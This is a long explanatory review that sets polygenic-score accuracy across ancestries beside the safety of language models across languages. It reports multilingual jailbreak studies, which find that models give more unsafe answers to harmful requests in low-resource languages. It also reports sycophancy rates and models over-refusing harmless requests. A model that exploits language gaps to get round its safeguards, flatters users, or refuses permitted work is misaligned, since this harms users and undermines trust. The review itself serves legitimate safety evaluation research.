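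However, the European figures come from a different study with a different set-up. The set-up matters a lot, since the refusal rate in English was 82.7% in that study and 39.3% in Shukla and colleagues' own tests, a difference of 43 points. Their tests also found a higher refusal rate in Hindi (43.8%) than in English. They describe the comparison between families as conceptual and plan a better controlled one, but they also wrongly call it "strong quantitative evidence".

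Their own tests do show a gap, with unsafe-answer rates of 4.7% in English, 6.1% in Hindi, about 10% in Marathi and Assamese, and 21% to 22% in Kannada and Gujarati. But this order doesn't follow distance from English. Gujarati is closely related to Hindi and Kannada belongs to an unrelated family, yet Gujarati and Kannada had almost the same rate.

Many of the replies were neither refusals nor harmful. One model, asked in Kannada for help with a crime, replied with facts about the Kannada language. Shukla and colleagues report that such replies made up 56% of the total in English, 50% in Hindi, 56% in Gujarati and 57.5% in Kannada, although they also say that these replies are more common outside English.

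Faruna (2026), in *LSR*, proposes a measure of loss that closely resembles relative accuracy:

loss in language *L* = 1 − (refusal rate in *L* ÷ refusal rate in English)

Faruna tested Gemini 2.5 Flash, which refused about 90% of harmful requests in English, 55% in Yoruba, 50% in Igbo, 40% in Hausa and 35% in Igala, a Nigerian language with about two million speakers. The formula divides each drop from the English rate by the English rate, which gives losses of 0.39, 0.44, 0.56 and 0.61. Faruna reports the drops themselves, which are 0.35, 0.40, 0.50 and 0.55.

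The order fits the idea that safety is weaker in languages with less text, but there were only 14 requests per language. The English requests were direct, while the others placed the harmful request in a cultural or historical setting, so language and framing changed together. The program that counted refusals also looked mainly for English phrases, so it could mistake a refusal written in Hausa for a harmful answer.

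### Sixty languages

In the broadest of these surveys, *How I Aligned Your Model* (October 2026), Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag built a dataset called MSafeTemp, partly from 200 harmful requests in an established English test. They produced many variants of each request in 60 languages and gave them to eight open models. They also wrote harmless requests that closely resemble the harmful ones, to measure over-refusal.

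The table gives the unsafe-answer rate for the original English requests, the translated variants and the variants adapted to local culture. The last column gives over-refusal, averaged over languages.

| Model | English | Translated | Localised | Over-refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.1% | 3.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.0% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 31.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 0.0% | 1.9% | 1.8% | 25.1% |
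| Gemma-4-31B | 6.5% | 4.2% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 13.0% | 5.3% | 2.6% | 7.7% |
| Apertus-8B | 8.5% | 10.1% | 12.2% | 10.2% |
| Apertus-70B | 8.5% | 13.0% | 6.0% | 5.3% |
| Olmo-3.1-32B | 0.0% | 13.7% | 11.9% | 4.6% |

Testing a model's safety only in English can mislead. Olmo gave no harmful answers to the 200 English requests, but its unsafe-answer rate on the translated requests was 13.7%. Qwen3.5 and GPT-OSS both had average unsafe-answer rates below 1%, but GPT-OSS refused almost a third of the harmless requests. Qwen3.5 refused only 3.5% of them, which suggests that a model can be consistently safe across languages without refusing everything that looks suspicious. However, Qwen3.5's over-refusal rate was 17.0% on a second set of requests.

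Over-refusal depends on how closely harmless requests resemble harmful ones. Human reviewers agreed with only 65% of the "harmless" labels in MSafeTemp, so some of the refusals counted as mistakes may have been reasonable. Over-refusal is rare for ordinary questions. *HealMed* (2026) reports that GPT-4o refused 2% of medical questions in Zulu, 1.5% in Swahili and none in English. Across nine languages, GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% and Gemini 3 Flash refused none.

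### When English comes out worst

Llama-3.3-70B gave unsafe answers more often to the original English requests than to the translated ones. Other models show a similar pattern. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) finds that 22 of 61 model configurations are more vulnerable in English than in low-resource languages.

Llama does worse in English than its average for the other languages, but it does even worse in some of those languages. When Neuwinger and colleagues varied the English requests in the same way as the translated ones, to make the comparison fairer, the English rate was 8.0%. Fifteen of the 59 other languages had higher rates, including Yoruba (16.0%), Nepali (15.7%), Japanese (14.5%) and Bengali (14.0%).

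Part of the difference between languages is how readily Llama refuses requests, harmful or not. In Dutch, its unsafe-answer rate was just 0.4%, but it also refused 27.8% of harmless requests. In Japanese, where unsafe answers were common, it refused only 0.7% of harmless requests, the same rate as in English.

Olmo's results show a similar trade-off. In French, it refused 11.3% of harmless requests and had an unsafe-answer rate of 2.4%, while in Greek the figures were 1.3% and 24.4%. As in the earlier diabetes example, a better rate on one measure does not necessarily mean better detection.

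Llama's poor result in Japanese probably reflects a real weakness, at least in this family of models, rather than an error by the automated judge. Aziz and colleagues used a different judge, different requests and different Llama models from Neuwinger and colleagues, yet both teams found unusually weak results in Japanese and Korean. This agreement matters because automated judges may be unreliable in Japanese. Aziz and colleagues checked theirs only on low-resource languages, and Frontier Model Forum's *Emerging Practices for Multilingual Evaluations for CBRN and Advanced Cyber Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, describes a ten-language test in which automated judges disagreed with human experts most in Japanese and Telugu.

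### Translated and localised requests

A translated request can still refer to American organisations or events. Neuwinger and colleagues therefore replaced some details with local ones, such as a group or institution known to speakers of the language. They did this only where the replacement fitted, so there are far fewer localised requests than translated ones.

Localisation lowered the average unsafe-answer rate for five of the seven models in the main statistical comparison, which leaves out Apertus-v1.5. But the rate rose sharply in some low-resource languages, which the averages do not show. In Hausa, it rose from 11.0% to 19.9% for Llama and from 11.1% to 38.6% for Apertus-v1.5, even though Apertus-v1.5's average over all languages barely changed.

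Localised requests also expose different failures. When Neuwinger and colleagues kept the wording fixed and changed only the details, the local and generic versions elicited harmful behaviour about equally often. But fewer than half of the harmful behaviours elicited by either version were elicited by both. A developer who tests only translations could therefore miss many failures, even with an accurate average failure rate. This problem has no obvious counterpart in genetic distance, because a person's genome stays the same whatever a doctor wants to predict, whereas speakers of the same language can ask about very different things.

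### More recent models

The gap is small or absent in some of the more recent commercial models. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) compares safety scores in English with scores across four languages, including English. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 scored the maximum of 1.00 on both. The 12 models that did not scored an average of 0.03 lower across the four languages than in English.

The reported drop is the English score minus the score on the full set, which is itself a quarter English, so the gap between English and the other three languages is a third larger than the drop. The largest drop was 0.12, for Gemini 2.5 Flash, which implies a gap of 0.16. DeepSeek V3.2 and R1 scored 0.03 higher on the full set than in English. The top two models had perfect scores, which leave no room to detect a small gap, so harder tests or languages with less training data might still reveal one.

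### Agreeing with the user

Safety training affects behaviour other than refusal, such as sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with a user's opinion whether or not it is correct or acceptable. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (Shah, Singh and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy in six open models and 38 languages, on topics ranging from entertainment to illegal activities.

They did not let the models write replies, because it would be hard to tell agreement from garbled text in a language the model barely knows. Instead, they gave each model two ready-made replies to the same prompt, one that agreed with the user and one that disagreed or declined. They then calculated how probable the model found each reply:

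score of a reply = sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens ÷ number of tokens

The table gives the share of cases counted as sycophantic, meaning that the agreeing reply had the higher score. The last column covers five languages, including Khmer, Lao and Burmese, that are almost absent from the data normally used to train models to follow instructions.

| Model | High-resource | Low-resource | Almost no training data |
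|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 24.1% | 31.5% | 35.2% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 26.3% | 42.5% | 45.2% |
| Aya Expanse 8B | 37.3% | 46.6% | 55.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 28.0% | 52.8% | 57.2% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 26.0% | 26.9% | 39.2% |
| Sarvam-M | 20.5% | 19.5% | 56.8% |

The gap between high-resource and low-resource languages nearly vanishes in Gemma 3 and Sarvam-M. Shah and colleagues attribute this to training and tokenizers that cover the Indian languages in the low-resource group. Some of those languages, such as Tamil, are unrelated to English, so good coverage seems able to make up for a language's distance from English. Sarvam-M still did badly in the languages with almost no training data.

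However, the high rates in those languages may not be sycophancy. A model that couldn't understand either reply would choose the agreeing one about half the time, unless the wording happened to favour one of them. Rates of 45% to 57% are consistent with this. Mistral's rise from 28.0% to 57.2% could therefore reflect the loss of its usual preference for disagreeing rather than a new preference for agreeing. The gaps were also about as large for harmless topics as for dangerous ones, which fits a general loss of understanding. In a few cases the rate for dangerous topics passed 70%, which is harder to attribute to chance, though biased wording could still contribute.

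Shah and colleagues also tested whether language family and script help predict sycophancy. Resource group alone explained between 32% and 72% of the variance, depending on the model, and adding family and script raised this to between 61% and 91%. Some of the increase is automatic, because when a family has only one language in the sample, the statistical model can fit that language exactly. With just 38 languages, this could account for much of the improvement.

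The study puts particular weight on tokenizer fertility, the average number of tokens a model needs for each word. If a model breaks words into many small pieces, it may represent their meaning poorly. But the study defines a word as the text between two spaces, and Khmer, Lao and Burmese don't normally put spaces between words, which inflates their fertility. These languages also have very little training data. The correlation between fertility and sycophancy may therefore reflect poor representation of words, the lack of spaces or the shortage of data.

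### A curve or a gap

Nobody has yet shown a smooth decline in safety with linguistic distance like the one Ding and colleagues found in genetics. *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* (2025) comes closest, with a rank correlation of −0.70 between models' general accuracy in ten languages and their rates of unsafe answers. But general accuracy measures a model's ability in a language, not the language's distance from English.

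A rough check against Neuwinger and colleagues' figures suggests that a curve based on distance from English would put some languages in the wrong order. English is a Germanic language, and Olmo's unsafe-answer rate in other Germanic languages ranged from 3.9% in German and 6.6% in Dutch to 15.4% in Luxembourgish and 16.1% in Icelandic. Several unrelated languages with more text had lower rates than Luxembourgish and Icelandic, including Chinese (3.0%), Indonesian (6.9%) and Vietnamese (9.1%).

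The evidence supports the narrower claim that several open models are less safe in languages with little text. The gap depends heavily on the model, and some models are less safe in English than in other languages on average. Even with a better measure of distance, a curve would be hard to establish. Geneticists can plot tens of thousands of people, while the largest of these surveys covers 60 languages, many of them too closely related to count as independent evidence.

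The curve might also change direction. To give an unsafe answer, a model has to understand the request and write a useful reply. Olmo's unsafe-answer rate was 7.8% in Amharic, a third of its rate in Greek, although it refused few harmless requests in either language. If Olmo knows Amharic too poorly to give much useful help, the low rate isn't evidence of good safety training, and unsafe answers could become more common as its Amharic improves.

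## Why polygenic scores lose accuracy across ancestries

A polygenic score can lose accuracy in a new population if its tag variants correlate less strongly with the causal variants there, or if the variants are rarer. It can also lose accuracy if DNA accounts for less of the trait's variation, or if other genes or the environment change the causal variants' effects.

The remedy for this loss of accuracy depends on its cause. If causal variants have the same effects in every population, geneticists can apply effect estimates from one population to others once they know which variants are causal. If the effects differ, geneticists have to estimate them separately in each population.

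### The relative-accuracy formula

Wang, Guo and colleagues (2020), in *Theoretical and empirical quantification of the accuracy of polygenic scores*, derived a formula that separates these causes. It predicts relative accuracy from the properties of a training population (1) and a target population (2):

relative accuracy ≈ *ρ*² × (*h*₂² ÷ *h*₁²) × *T*² × (*V*₁ ÷ *V*₂)

- *ρ* is the correlation between the causal variants' effects in the two populations.
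- *h*² is the trait's heritability, the share of its variation that comes from DNA.
- *T* combines the effects of linkage disequilibrium and variant frequency.
- *V* is the variance of the score, which reflects how widely people's scores spread.

In the simple case where each tag stands in for one causal variant, the formula for *T* is

*T* = sum of (√(*p*₂(1 − *p*₂) ÷ (*p*₁(1 − *p*₁))) × *r*₁*r*₂) ÷ sum of *r*₁²

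Both sums run over the variants in the score, where *p* is a variant's frequency and *r* is the correlation between the tag and its causal variant. The term *p*(1 − *p*) reflects how much people differ at a variant. It is largest at *p* = 0.5 and shrinks towards zero as one version becomes rare. Because the formula multiplies *r*₁ by *r*₂, a tag whose correlation changes direction in the target population lowers the score's accuracy.

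### A worked example

Suppose a score has two variants that each contribute half of its variance in the training population. The first has a frequency of 0.5 in both populations. The second has a frequency of 0.3 in the training population but only 0.05 in the target population. Heritability is the same in both, the causal effects correlate perfectly, and each tag matches its causal variant exactly. The calculation is then:

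- square root for the first variant: 1
- square root for the second: √(0.0475 ÷ 0.21) ≈ 0.476
- *T*² = ((1 + 0.476) ÷ 2)² ≈ 0.544
- *V*₁ ÷ *V*₂ = (1 + 1) ÷ (1 + 0.226) ≈ 1.631
- relative accuracy ≈ 0.544 × 1.631 ≈ 0.89

Suppose the tags' *r*² with the causal variants falls from 0.8 in the training population to 0.6 in the target population. This multiplies relative accuracy by 0.6 ÷ 0.8, or 0.75. If the causal effects also correlate at 0.98 instead of 1 between the two populations, the formula multiplies the result by 0.98², or about 0.96.

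| Change in the target population | Multiplier | Relative accuracy so far |
|---|---|---|
| Second variant becomes rarer | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Tags weaken | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Causal effects correlate at 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

A correlation of 0.98 lowers the final figure very little. A correlation of 0.75, which some studies have estimated for height, would lower it to 0.37.

In the first row, a score made of the true causal variants loses accuracy even though their effects correlate perfectly. This happens because the model assumes that each causal variant explains the same amount of variation in every population. A variant that becomes rarer must then have a larger effect per copy, about 2.1 times as large in this example, while the score keeps its old weight. If the effect per copy stayed the same, a score with every causal variant would still capture all the genetic variation, and rarity could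 lower its accuracy only by lowering the trait's heritability.

The assumption fits strong natural selection against variants with large effects, which keeps them rare. When Wang, Guo and colleagues also simulated weaker selection, the formula predicted too large a loss of accuracy. When they had to guess which variants were causal, as researchers do with real traits, the formula underestimated relative accuracy by about 2 percentage points for South Asian ancestry, 6.5 for East Asian and 8.5 for African. They therefore treat its predictions as an upper bound on the loss from differences in tagging and allele frequency.

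### Simulated traits

Wang, Guo and colleagues simulated traits using the genomes of UK Biobank participants to estimate how much accuracy scores could lose from differences in tagging and variant frequency alone. Each trait had 1,000, 5,000 or 10,000 causal variants, whose effects correlated perfectly between populations. They trained the scores on 313,284 people of European ancestry and removed the causal variants from the data, so each score had to rely on tags.

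Average relative accuracy was about 91% for South Asian ancestry, 77% for East Asian and 46% for African. A score can therefore lose more than half its accuracy even when the causal variants are the same and their effects correlate perfectly.

The formula's average predictions came within five percentage points of these results. The team also ran the formula treating the tags as the causal variants, which left only the frequency differences. It then predicted a relative accuracy for African ancestry about twice the true figure. In these simulations, weaker tagging reduced accuracy more than differences in frequency did.

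The team also varied the size of the training cohort between 100,000 and 300,000 people. A larger cohort made the scores more accurate by the same proportion in every ancestry group, so more data from the same population would improve predictions for everyone without closing the relative gap.

### How much of the real loss the formula explains

For real traits, nobody has a full list of causal variants. Wang, Guo and colleagues therefore treated every variant near a tag as a candidate if it correlated well enough with the tag (an *r*² above 0.45). They then predicted relative accuracy from tagging and frequency alone and compared it with the observed figure:

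share of loss explained = (1 − predicted relative accuracy) ÷ (1 − observed relative accuracy)

If the predicted relative accuracy is 0.40 and the observed figure is 0.25, tagging and frequency explain 0.60 of the 0.75 loss, or 80%. The analysis covered five quantitative traits and three diseases. For African ancestry, tagging and frequency explained 70 to 80% of the loss for traits such as body mass index and type 2 diabetes.

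*Dissecting the Predictive Accuracy of Polygenic Indexes for Behavioral Phenotypes* (Alemu, Young and colleagues, 2025) extended the analysis to 52 traits, including education, personality and substance use, with data from the UK Biobank and an American study of people over 50. Its scores covered about 2.9 million variants, whereas the earlier team used only those that passed the strict significance threshold.

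| Ancestry | Relative accuracy, 8 traits (Wang, Guo and colleagues) | Share of loss explained | Relative accuracy, 52 traits (Alemu and colleagues) | Share of loss explained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Asian | 72% | 37% | 51% | 25% |
| East Asian | 64% | 57% | 37% | 34% |
| African | 24% | 86% | 24% | 82% |

Both studies attribute most of the loss of accuracy for African ancestry to differences in tagging and allele frequency, but the larger study attributes most of the loss for the Asian groups to other factors.

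The shares can mislead, though, because the formula multiplies its terms while the shares are based on differences. Alemu and colleagues predicted an average relative accuracy of 36% for African ancestry from tagging and frequency, but the observed average was 24%. The other causes therefore removed about a third of the accuracy that was left. The same rough calculation gives about 40% for South Asian ancestry (from 87% to 51%) and just over half for East Asian (from 79% to 37%). The other causes still matter for African ancestry, but there is less accuracy left for them to remove.

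### Differences between traits

Scores for blood measurements generally kept more of their accuracy than scores for cognition and education. Among people of African ancestry in the UK Biobank, Alemu and colleagues found an average relative accuracy of 0.36 for blood measurements and 0.12 for cognition and education. Tagging and frequency also tended to explain less of the loss for traits that depend heavily on behaviour. They explained only about 10% of the loss in either Asian group for chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, whose leading cause is smoking.

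For LDL cholesterol, however, tagging and frequency explained more than 130% of the loss in African ancestry, which means that the score lost less accuracy than the formula predicted. Wang, Guo and colleagues found a similar anomaly and traced part of the score's unusual accuracy to one variant with a large effect. Its frequency is about 0.03 in European ancestry and 0.16 in African ancestry. With the same effect per copy, it would contribute more than four times as much variance at the higher frequency. When the team removed it from the score, relative accuracy for African ancestry fell from 40% to 16%. A score can therefore also gain accuracy when an important variant is more common in the target population.

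### Heritability and family effects

Alemu and colleagues also added heritability to the calculation, which the earlier study had assumed to be equal across populations. For height in African ancestry, tagging, frequency and heritability together explained almost all of the loss in accuracy. For most other traits, the non-European samples were too small to estimate heritability precisely.

The height result may count poor tagging twice, because researchers usually estimate heritability from the same kinds of variants they use in scores, and poor tagging lowers that estimate too. Guo, Bakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying genetic heterogeneity between continental populations for human height*, estimated the heritability of height at 0.50 in European ancestry and 0.39 in African. When they used only the variants on a DNA chip called Human Origins, the estimates were much lower but almost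 equal (0.14 and 0.13). The team suspects that the original gap arose because the usual set of variants favours European populations.

Some of the lost accuracy may instead have come from family circumstances and how people choose partners, as in the earlier comparison of siblings. Alemu and colleagues built a second set of scores using weights from family-based studies, which largely remove these effects. With these scores, relative accuracy for body mass index in people of African ancestry rose from 0.05 to 0.34.

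That was the only clear improvement after the team corrected for multiple comparisons. The family-based studies had much less data, and for 19 of 24 traits their scores had no detectable accuracy in people of African ancestry. Family effects may therefore explain part of the loss for some traits, but the evidence is limited.

### Comparing effects between populations

The formula does not show whether causal variants have the same effects in different populations. Early evidence suggested that many do. *High Trans-ethnic Replicability of GWAS Results Implies Common Causal Variants* (Marigorta and Navarro, 2013) surveyed studies of 28 diseases. Most variants linked to disease in Europeans were also linked to disease in East Asians, and their effect sizes correlated strongly. Far fewer had replicated in people of African ancestry. Weaker tagging could produce this pattern even if the causal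 variants were the same, although there was also less research in African populations.

Later studies estimated the correlation between effects directly and often found values well below 1. Guo and colleagues compared 49,839 people of European ancestry with 17,426 of African ancestry and found correlations of 0.75 for height and 0.68 for body mass index. The *ρ*² term alone would then reduce relative accuracy to 0.56 and 0.46.

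Guo and colleagues also list earlier estimates of the correlation between European and East Asian populations for several diseases: about 0.76 for Crohn's disease, 0.46 for rheumatoid arthritis and 0.33 for major depression. *Maintenance of Complex Trait Variation*, a review, notes that diagnostic criteria and measurement practices may partly explain the differences between populations, but that interactions with the environment and with other genes are more likely explanations. It also describes evidence that effects differ most in and around functional parts of the genome, such as those that switch genes on. Variants there account for an unusually large part of heritability, so differences in their effects could matter more than expected from the number of variants.

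Some causal variants may themselves differ between populations. *Genetic correlation for alcohol consumption between Europeans and East Asians* estimates that about 42% of the variants that affect drinking in either population affect it in both. The method can miss a weak effect in one population, especially in a smaller sample, so some variants that look specific to one population may be shared.

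### One genome with two ancestries

Two populations usually differ in linkage disequilibrium, environment and the rest of their genomes at once, so it is hard to tell from comparing them which difference lowers a score's accuracy. Studying people of mixed ancestry helps researchers separate these differences.

Someone with recent African and European ancestors inherits stretches of chromosome from each side. Within the European stretches, tags generally correlate with causal variants much as they do in Europeans. But the rest of that person's genome may be mostly African, and their environment may differ from that of people with only European ancestry. If a score trained on Europeans works equally well on European stretches in both groups, the causal variants probably have similar effects in both. If it works badly only on the African stretches, the likely causes are differences in tagging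 and variant frequency.

In *Fine-scale population structure and widespread conservation of genetic effect sizes*, Hu, Ferreira and colleagues (2025) turned this idea into a method called ANCHOR. They first estimated weights from 343,047 white British participants in the UK Biobank. They then used software to work out the ancestry of each stretch of the chromosomes of 8,003 other participants, who had varying amounts of African ancestry (84% on average).

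For each person, they calculated one score from the European stretches and another from the African stretches. They adjusted both for the average frequency of each variant in that ancestry, because otherwise the scores would partly reflect how much European or African ancestry a person has. Finally, they fitted a model of this form, with additional terms for age, sex and similar factors:

trait = *β*(European) × European score + *β*(African) × African score + other factors

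Each *β* is the average increase in the trait for one extra unit of that score. ANCHOR divides *β*(European) by the corresponding slope in people of British or Irish ancestry. In an invented example, one extra unit of a height score is associated with an extra 0.80 cm among British people. In people of mixed ancestry, it is associated with an extra 0.78 cm for European stretches of DNA and 0.27 cm for African stretches. The ratio for the European stretches is about 0.98, which suggests that the causal variants act almost identically in both groups.

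Across 53 quantitative traits, Hu and colleagues estimated a ratio of 0.98 ± 0.07. They found no significant difference in effects for 47 of the traits. Of the other six, sitting height and two measures of lung function had ratios below 1, while white blood cell count, red blood cell count and albumin (a blood protein) had ratios above 1. With 53 tests, chance would likely produce two or three such exceptions, and none of the six remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

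The score was about a third as predictive on African stretches of the genome as on European stretches. Hu and colleagues therefore attribute most of the loss to differences in linkage disequilibrium and allele frequency.

### What the ratio can miss

The ratio of slopes equals the correlation between effects only if the effects are about equally large in both groups. If effects correlated at 0.8 but were 1.25 times as large in people of African ancestry, the ratio would still be 1. Hu and colleagues consider this unlikely, because the lower correlation and the larger effects would have to cancel out across many unrelated traits.

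A more general objection comes from Aw, Mandla and colleagues (2025), in *Hidden structure in polygenic scores and the challenge of disentangling ancestry interactions*. They consider a model in which a variant's effect depends on a person's overall ancestry, where *a* is the African share of the genome:

effect in one person = (1 − *a*) × European effect + *a* × African effect

Suppose a variant adds 1.0 cm to height in people with only European ancestry and 0.2 cm in people with only African ancestry. In a mixed group, people whose DNA at that variant is European might average 78% African ancestry across the genome, and those whose DNA there is African might average 80%. The variant would then add an average of 0.38 cm in the first group and 0.36 cm in the second. These averages are close because ancestry at one stretch of DNA is only weakly related to ancestry in the rest of the genome.

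Aw and colleagues tested this model on the genomes of 9,324 American patients of mixed ancestry. Even when they set the true correlation of effects between the two populations at 0.2, the average effects on stretches of African and European ancestry correlated at 0.989 or more. A high correlation between stretches within one mixed group, such as the 0.94 an earlier study estimated for height, is therefore weak evidence that the two populations share effects.

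ANCHOR is less vulnerable to this objection because it also uses a comparison group outside the mixed population. If effects correlated at 0.2 and depended on overall ancestry, European stretches of DNA in people with 80% African ancestry would have a slope about 0.36 times the British slope. Hu and colleagues instead found ratios close to 1 at every level of African ancestry they could test.

ANCHOR measures only average effects, so it cannot rule out differences between individuals that cancel out within each group. Hu and colleagues also found that average effects differ between men and women. They studied only UK residents, who share a health system and many living conditions, and effects might differ more between countries. The method largely misses variants that are absent or very rare in Europe, because it starts from weights estimated in white British people.

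Most of this evidence concerns African and European ancestry. *Quantitative trait loci mapping of gene expression and chromatin accessibility* applies a similar within-genome comparison to gene activity in people from Costa Rica and Colombia, and reports shared effects between Latin American and European ancestries. But the comparison included only 97 people, and gene activity in cells is only indirectly related to traits such as height. ANCHOR does not directly test East or South Asian ancestry, for which tagging and frequency explain much less of the loss.

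### Why the estimates disagree

One reason is that researchers define a variant's effect differently. ANCHOR compares the change in a trait for each copy of a variant. Other methods first scale each variant by how much it varies in the population. *Evaluating the estimation of genetic correlation and heritability using summary statistics* explains that Popcorn, one method for comparing populations, can estimate the correlation under either definition.

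The correlation between populations can depend on whether it is calculated from per-copy effects or scaled effects. The second variant in the worked example has a frequency of 0.3 in one population and 0.05 in the other. If each copy adds the same amount to height in both, the scaled effect in the second population is 0.476 times as large as in the first. Across many variants, these differences can make the correlation between scaled effects less than 1 even when each variant has the same per-copy effect in both populations.

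Common methods for estimating genetic correlation across ancestries assume one fixed relationship between a variant's frequency and its effect. Momin, Shin and colleagues (2023), in *A method for an unbiased estimate of cross-ancestry genetic correlation*, found that this relationship differs between ancestry groups, and their simulations showed that the usual assumption can bias the estimate. After they allowed for the difference, the correlation for body mass index between African and European ancestry was still significantly below 1, so the difference doesn't explain all of the disagreement between the groups.

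Some of the remaining difference may come from tagging. Guo and colleagues compared variants whose linkage disequilibrium differs little between European and African populations with variants where it differs more. For height, the correlation was 0.92 in the first group and 0.59 in the second. This gap could be due to chance (*p* = 0.076), but it is in the direction expected if poor tagging makes shared effects look different.

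The environment may matter too. Guo and colleagues' European participants lived in Britain, but about two-thirds of their initial African-ancestry sample came from American studies. When they compared the two ancestry groups within the UK Biobank, the median correlation across 42 other traits was 0.94. Genetic effects on those traits may be more similar across ancestries than effects on height and body mass index, so the comparison doesn't isolate the environment. Momin and colleagues also used only UK Biobank data and still found a difference for body mass index.

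ANCHOR's estimate is the most convincing for blood and body measurements within one country, because it makes few assumptions about how effects are distributed and checks them in a second group. The lower estimates are still a reason for caution about diseases, behaviour and comparisons between countries. Hu and colleagues acknowledge they cannot fully explain why earlier methods produced different estimates.

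### How shared causes can coexist with a failing score

If causal variants have the same effects across ancestries, something else must explain a threefold loss of predictive power on stretches of African ancestry. Hu and colleagues simulated traits with identical effects and found a loss of less than twofold when a trait had more than 100 causal variants. They suspect the real loss is larger because natural selection has made the real causal variants differ more in frequency between ancestries than the randomly chosen variants in the simulations.

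Yair and Coop (2022), in *Population differentiation of polygenic score predictions under stabilizing selection*, show how polygenic scores can lose accuracy across populations even when selection favours the same trait value everywhere. Suppose people of medium height have the most children in two separate populations. Selection then keeps average height stable, but it also tends to eliminate the rarer version of each variant that affects height. The two populations lose different variants and new mutations replace them, so the genetic basis of height can change even while the average stays the same.

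Their simplest approximation for this process is

share of original variance remaining ≈ exp(−*F* × (1 + *S* ÷ 4))

Here *F* measures how far chance alone has moved variant frequencies apart, and *S* is the strength of selection on a variant, which rises with the square of its effect. If *F* is 0.1, about 90% of the variance remains for a variant under no selection, but only about 70% for a variant with an *S* of 10. A score trained in one population therefore misses a growing part of the variation in the other, even if every shared variant has the same effect in both.

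A predictor learned in one population can fail in another even when the trait has the same causes in both. ANCHOR shows this within individual genomes, where the same weights work well on one stretch of a chromosome and badly on the next. A drop in a score's accuracy is therefore weak evidence that the biology differs. Likewise, a low refusal rate in Zulu would not establish that a language model lacks a concept of harm in that language.

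## Separating the causes of unsafe answers with a statistical model

The average refusal rate of 43.9% that Aziz and colleagues found in low-resource languages could have several causes, which the rate alone does not separate. A model might refuse too little in every language, or in just one. Some languages might be difficult for all models, some requests might be hard to refuse in any language, and a particular request might go wrong in a particular translation.

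Exam boards have a similar problem, since a low mark can mean a weak student or a hard question. They use item response theory, which estimates each student's ability and each question's difficulty from a table of who answered what correctly. In *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?*, Zhang and colleagues adapted it to safety by treating language models as students, harmful prompts as questions, and safe answers as correct.

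The team used MultiJail, a set of 315 prompts in ten languages. They tested 16 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek at up to four levels of randomness, which made 61 configurations. Each configuration answered every prompt ten times in every language, producing about 1.9 million responses.

### The formula

The formula gives the chance that model *j* answers prompt *i* safely in language *L*:

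chance of a safe answer = *σ*(*α*ᵢ × (*θ*ⱼ − *D*ⱼL − *β*ᵢ − *γ*L − *τ*ᵢL))

- *θ* is the model's general safety, which applies in every language.
- *D* is the model's own deficit in that language.
- *β* is the prompt's hardness, meaning how difficult it is to refuse in English.
- *γ* is the language's overall difficulty, shared by all models and prompts.
- *τ* is the gap specific to one prompt in one language.
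- *α* is the prompt's discrimination, or how sharply it separates safer models from less safe ones.

The function *σ*(*x*) = 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. It maps zero to 50% and large positive numbers to nearly 100%. English is the reference language, so *D*, *γ* and *τ* are all zero for English.

In an invented example, discrimination is 1, the model's general safety is 2 and the prompt's hardness is 0. The table subtracts the other three terms one at a time.

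| Step | Total | Chance of a safe answer |
|---|---|---|
| English | 2.0 | 88% |
| Model's deficit of 0.5 | 1.5 | 82% |
| Language difficulty of 0.3 | 1.2 | 77% |
| Prompt gap of 0.6 | 0.6 | 65% |

The terms can be added only before *σ* converts their sum to a probability. The prompt gap lowers the chance of a safe answer by 12 percentage points here because it is applied last, but would lower it by only 8 if applied first. The same three terms also have a much smaller effect, in percentage points, on a very safe model. With a general safety of 5, they would lower the chance of a safe answer from 99.3% to 97.3%, though unsafe answers would still become four times as common. A small drop in a very safe model's score can therefore reflect the same underlying weakness as a large drop in a less safe model's score.

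### Why the formula needs anchor prompts

Suppose that, in Swahili, the total falls by 0.9 for one prompt and by 0.3 for another. Swahili might have an overall difficulty of 0.3 with a gap of 0.6 on the first prompt, or an overall difficulty of 0.9 with a gap of −0.6 on the second. Both versions predict the same answers, so we couldn't tell them apart with any amount of data.

Researchers can choose between these versions by using anchor prompts, which they assume are equally hard in every language after allowing for the language's overall difficulty. If the second prompt is an anchor, its gap is zero, and the first version must be right. Zhang and colleagues chose 40 anchors and held their gaps close to zero. For the other 275 prompts, they built in the expectation that most gaps are small and a few are large.

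Anchors don't separate every pair of terms. If every model's deficit in Swahili rose by 0.3 and the language's difficulty fell by 0.3, the predictions would stay the same, even for the anchors. The split between these two terms depends on the team's prior assumptions about how large each is likely to be.

### Models that are least safe in English

English was the least safe of the ten languages for 22 of the 61 configurations. Many configurations are the same model at different settings, so they aren't independent, but the proportion is similar with one configuration per model (6 of 16).

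The reversal was strong in xAI's Grok models, which had an unsafe-answer rate of 22.0% in English and 12.3% in Bengali. Versions that reply without first reasoning through the request accounted for most of the difference, with rates of 35.4% in English and 18.8% in Bengali. Leaving out replies that showed incomprehension changed the rates by less than a percentage point, which suggests that incomprehension doesn't explain the lower rate in Bengali.

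*Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) also reports more harmful content in English than in Chinese. Among open models, the pattern can depend on the test. On a second set of 500 prompts, Neuwinger and colleagues again found that Llama-3.3-70B was less safe in English (6.7% unsafe answers, against 5.6% for translated prompts). But Gemma-4-31B, which had been less safe in English on their first set, was safer in English on the second (0.8% against 3.2%). In *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), the smaller Llama-3.1-8B was also safer in English, giving no unsafe answers to 75 English prompts but 35 unsafe answers to 375 prompts in five other languages.

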